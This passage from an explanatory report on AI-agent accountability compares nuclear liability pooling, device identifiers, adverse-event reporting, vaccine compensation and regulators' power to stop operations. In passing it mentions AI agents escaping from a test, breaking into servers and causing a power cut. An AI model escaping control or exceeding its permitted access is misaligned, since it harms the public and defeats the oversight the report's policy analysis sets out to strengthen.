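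The industry's most unusual arrangement, known as channelling, concerns compensation. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, a reactor's owner takes on liability for nuclear harm to the public, even if a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident. Victims don't have to work out which of many contractors was at fault, and the contractors don't each need to insure against the same disaster. If the NRC formally declares a severe release of radiation, the owner must also give up most of its legal defences, so victims don't have to prove carelessness.

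Reactor owners must carry insurance and also insure one another. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the amounts available after an accident at one reactor.

| Source of money | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurers of the site | $500 million |
| Industry pool | The owners of 95 reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
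| Surcharge of 5% on the pool | The same owners | About $0.75 billion |
| Anything further | Congress decides | No set amount |

The industry's liability is therefore capped at about $16.3 billion. Owners pay into the pool only after an accident. They pay at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full amount would take about seven years.

Smaller claims can be paid much faster. During the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, and later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts total payments, including legal costs, at about $71 million.

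But the last lawsuits over Three Mile Island ended only in 2003. The NRC had not declared the accident a severe release, and roughly 2,000 people who blamed radiation for their illnesses lost their cases because they couldn't prove the connection. Channelling makes it clear whom to sue, but victims may still have to prove what made them ill.

### Certain payment and weaker incentives

The owner that causes an accident pays the same share per reactor into the pool as every other owner. Suppose a $2 million safety system would cut the chance of a $16 billion accident by one in a thousand. It would prevent $16 million of expected harm but save the owner of one reactor only about $166,000 in expected payments to the pool, so an owner that thought only about those payments wouldn't buy it.

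Critics therefore call the cap a subsidy. According to media reports, the 2011 Fukushima disaster caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service compares this with the $47.8 billion limit that would apply to a similar accident at three American reactors. Supporters reply that victims get an assured source of money, which they would not have if they sued a bankrupt utility.

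Owners have other reasons to be careful. An accident can destroy a valuable plant, and the NRC can require the safety system or shut the reactor. Insurers try hard to price the risk at each site, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. But the average premium for a single-reactor site was only about $1.1 million in 2025, so even doubling it would be a mild penalty. The pool also gives every owner a stake in its rivals' safety. After Three Mile Island, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects members' plants and presses weak ones to improve. Inspection probably does more for safety than liability does, while Price-Anderson is better at getting victims paid.

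### Copying the nuclear scheme for AI

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a similar scheme for frontier AI developers. Developers alone would be liable for catastrophic events, up to a limit and without proof of fault, and would have to carry insurance. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel among the industries it examines. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends that Congress prepare a layered scheme but introduce it in stages. The first stage would be a federal database of AI incidents, because insurers need figures on the frequency and size of losses.

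A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from AI, adopts only part of the nuclear approach. Frontier developers would be strictly liable for catastrophes, and contracts forcing others to reimburse them would be void. But liability wouldn't be fully channelled to developers, because victims would keep their existing claims against other companies.

A pool would be harder to build for AI. The nuclear pool has 95 reactors, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models. If six developers had to raise $15 billion, each would owe $2.5 billion. Some could afford that, but a single fault in a widely copied technique might affect all six at once. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) adds that the parties could dispute what counts as an "AI incident". Instruments can measure a radiation release, but people may argue for months over whether an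 agent caused a power cut.

Channelling also depends on choosing the right party. A reactor's owner controls the whole plant, but a model's developer often doesn't know what a vendor has connected to the model. Making the developer pay for every bad purchase would simplify the clinic's claim, but it would give the glove vendor less reason to check suppliers. The nuclear scheme better fits rare disasters that start with the developer's own agents, such as an agent escaping from a test.

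### Identifying a box of gloves

Medical devices carry a code, the unique device identifier, that would have helped the clinic. Its first part, the device identifier, specifies the manufacturer and the version or model. Its second part, the production identifier, can give the batch, serial number or expiry date. A hospital that records both parts can find all its implants from a faulty batch and the patients who received them.

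The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and devices, runs a database where anyone can look up the first part. An entry shows whether the manufacturer packages the product as sterile. The EU's device database has a similar field, but registration there became compulsory only in 2026.

The clinic's mandate could have required its agent to find this entry before buying gloves, which would have given the agent a source other than a stranger's web page. The check would take almost no effort and require no change to the agent's identity or logs, but it would still depend on the manufacturer's entry being correct and on the merchant sending the product it advertised. It may be the best available fix for this particular failure.

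### Reports of side effects

Drug regulators learn about many harms from reports by doctors, patients and companies. The person reporting has to suspect a link between the drug and the harm but doesn't have to prove it. In the United States, doctors usually report voluntarily, while a drug company has 15 days to report a reaction that is both serious and unexpected. Device manufacturers generally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause either.

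Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006) and found that a median of 94% of reactions were never reported to regulators. In the middle half of the studies, the figure ranged from 82% to 98%. Across that range, 100 reports could represent between about 560 and 5,000 reactions.

Severe harms are more likely to be reported than mild ones. Rosenthal and Chen, in *The Reporting Sensitivities of Two Passive Surveillance Systems for Vaccine Adverse Events* (1995), estimated that the American vaccine surveillance system received reports of 72% of polio cases caused by the oral vaccine but less than 1% of rashes after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. A register of AI agents' mistakes would probably receive reports of most deleted databases but very few slightly overpriced orders.

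Regulators can still learn something by comparing proportions. If *a* of a drug's *n* reports mention liver failure, and *c* of the *m* reports about all other drugs do, the proportional reporting ratio is

PRR = (a/n) ÷ (c/m)

If liver problems are mentioned in 20 of 400 reports about one drug and 1,000 of 100,000 reports about the others, the ratio is 5% ÷ 1% = 5. A regulator can use this ratio to decide what to investigate, though it doesn't prove that the drug harms the liver. The calculation doesn't require knowing how many people took the drug, but publicity can distort the ratio by encouraging reports about one product. Card networks could compare complaints about purchasing agents in the same way. An agent with an unusually high share of "not as described" disputes would deserve attention even if most buyers never complain.

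Reports of harm are much less useful when the harm also has other common causes. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a clinical trial found that long-term use roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Many of the patients were old enough to be at risk anyway, so their doctors had little reason to suspect the drug. An agent that slightly favours one supplier could go unnoticed for the same reason. Somebody has to run controlled tests or examine a random sample of orders to find such effects.

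The FDA can also inspect factories and withdraw a drug's approval. The manufacturer usually does much of the investigation and holds most of the records, as AI companies do, but it needs the FDA's permission to keep selling the drug.

### Compensation without fault

In the 1980s, lawsuits over childhood vaccines drove several manufacturers out of the American market and raised fears of shortages. Congress responded in 1986 with a compensation programme for covered vaccines. People must usually apply to it before they can sue a manufacturer. Specialist judges decide the claims, with the government as the opposing party. The money comes from a tax on each dose of 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents.

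A table lists injuries and the period after vaccination in which each must appear. If someone has a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a tetanus vaccine, for example, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government shows another cause. People with unlisted injuries have to prove that the vaccine caused them. No claimant has to show that the vaccine was defective or that anyone was careless.

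The programme has paid out more than $5 billion, but the Government Accountability Office found in 2014 that most claims filed since 1999 had taken several years. Payments for pain and suffering are still capped at $250,000, the figure Congress chose in 1986. The tax is the same for safer and riskier vaccines, so the incentive to improve safety has to come from licensing and safety monitoring.

A fund of this kind could work for a list of small, easily recognised mistakes by agents, which might include buying a non-sterile product when the mandate requires a sterile one. If one order in 1,000 involved a listed mistake and the average loss was €200, a levy of 20 cents per order would cover the claims, excluding administrative costs. The clinic would get its money without a replay of the order, but the fund would need to charge error-prone vendors more, or they would have no reason to improve.

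### The five industries and AI agents

| | Identification | Record | Investigator | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Registration mark, linked to an owner and a type | Flight data and cockpit voice recorders | An independent public body | Grounding, loss of licences, lawsuits |
| Driverless cars | Number plate and, in some states, an operator's permit | The operator's sensor data; compulsory crash reports | Federal and state regulators, often using the operator's data | Suspended permits, recalls, fines, lawsuits |
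| Securities markets | Codes for firms and customers, and in Europe for algorithms | Reports from every firm that handles an order | Regulators and exchanges | Trading halts, cancelled trades, fines, bans |
| Nuclear power | A licence for each reactor | Plant records and compulsory event reports | A regulator with inspectors on site | Shutdown; the owner and an industry pool pay up to a cap |
| Medicines and devices | Product and batch codes | Factory records; reports of harm, most of which never arrive | Regulators and manufacturers | Recall, loss of approval, lawsuits; no-fault payments for some vaccines |
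| AI agents, late 2026 | No common identifier; separate company and national schemes | Whatever the developer, vendor or deployer keeps | Often the developer or people it invites; sometimes a government | Lawsuits, most of them undecided; loss of an account; voluntary pauses |

The industries where accountability works fairly well have a limited number of companies, which need permission to operate. Anyone can deploy an AI agent in an afternoon, so licensing every deployer would be unworkable. But few companies train the most capable models, and few networks handle card payments. Open-weight models aside, regulators could put duties on those companies, as they do on brokers, without licensing everyone who uses their services.

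Most of these industries also undergo physical inspection. An inspector can watch a reactor's control room, visit a drug factory or examine an empty bolt hole. Inspectors could visit an AI developer's offices, but the agent's actions would mostly be visible only in records that the developer or its customers control. Securities regulators manage with little physical evidence because an order on an exchange has to pass through a registered firm, and when one firm passes an order to another, both report it. This is the most promising model for agents that buy and sell, but it would help much less with agents that break into servers.

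The other shared feature is a regulator that can stop operations. In the United States, the FAA can ground a type of aircraft, the NRC can shut a reactor and the FDA can withdraw a drug. No American regulator has equally clear legal authority over AI agents that are already running. The advocacy group ARI (2026) says the Trump administration regularly blocks releases of frontier models using unspecified criteria. Even if that is accurate, blocking a new model doesn't stop an old one, and a developer can't easily challenge a decision without knowing the standard used.

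The power to stop an agent is also of little use if the decision takes a week. After the Flash Crash, American exchanges adopted automatic pauses that halt trading in a share when its price moves too far within a few minutes, even if nobody yet knows the cause. A payment network could similarly hold orders from an agent product when complaints about it suddenly rise. That wouldn't have saved the first clinic's €4,800, but it could stop the next hundred orders while somebody looked for the web page.
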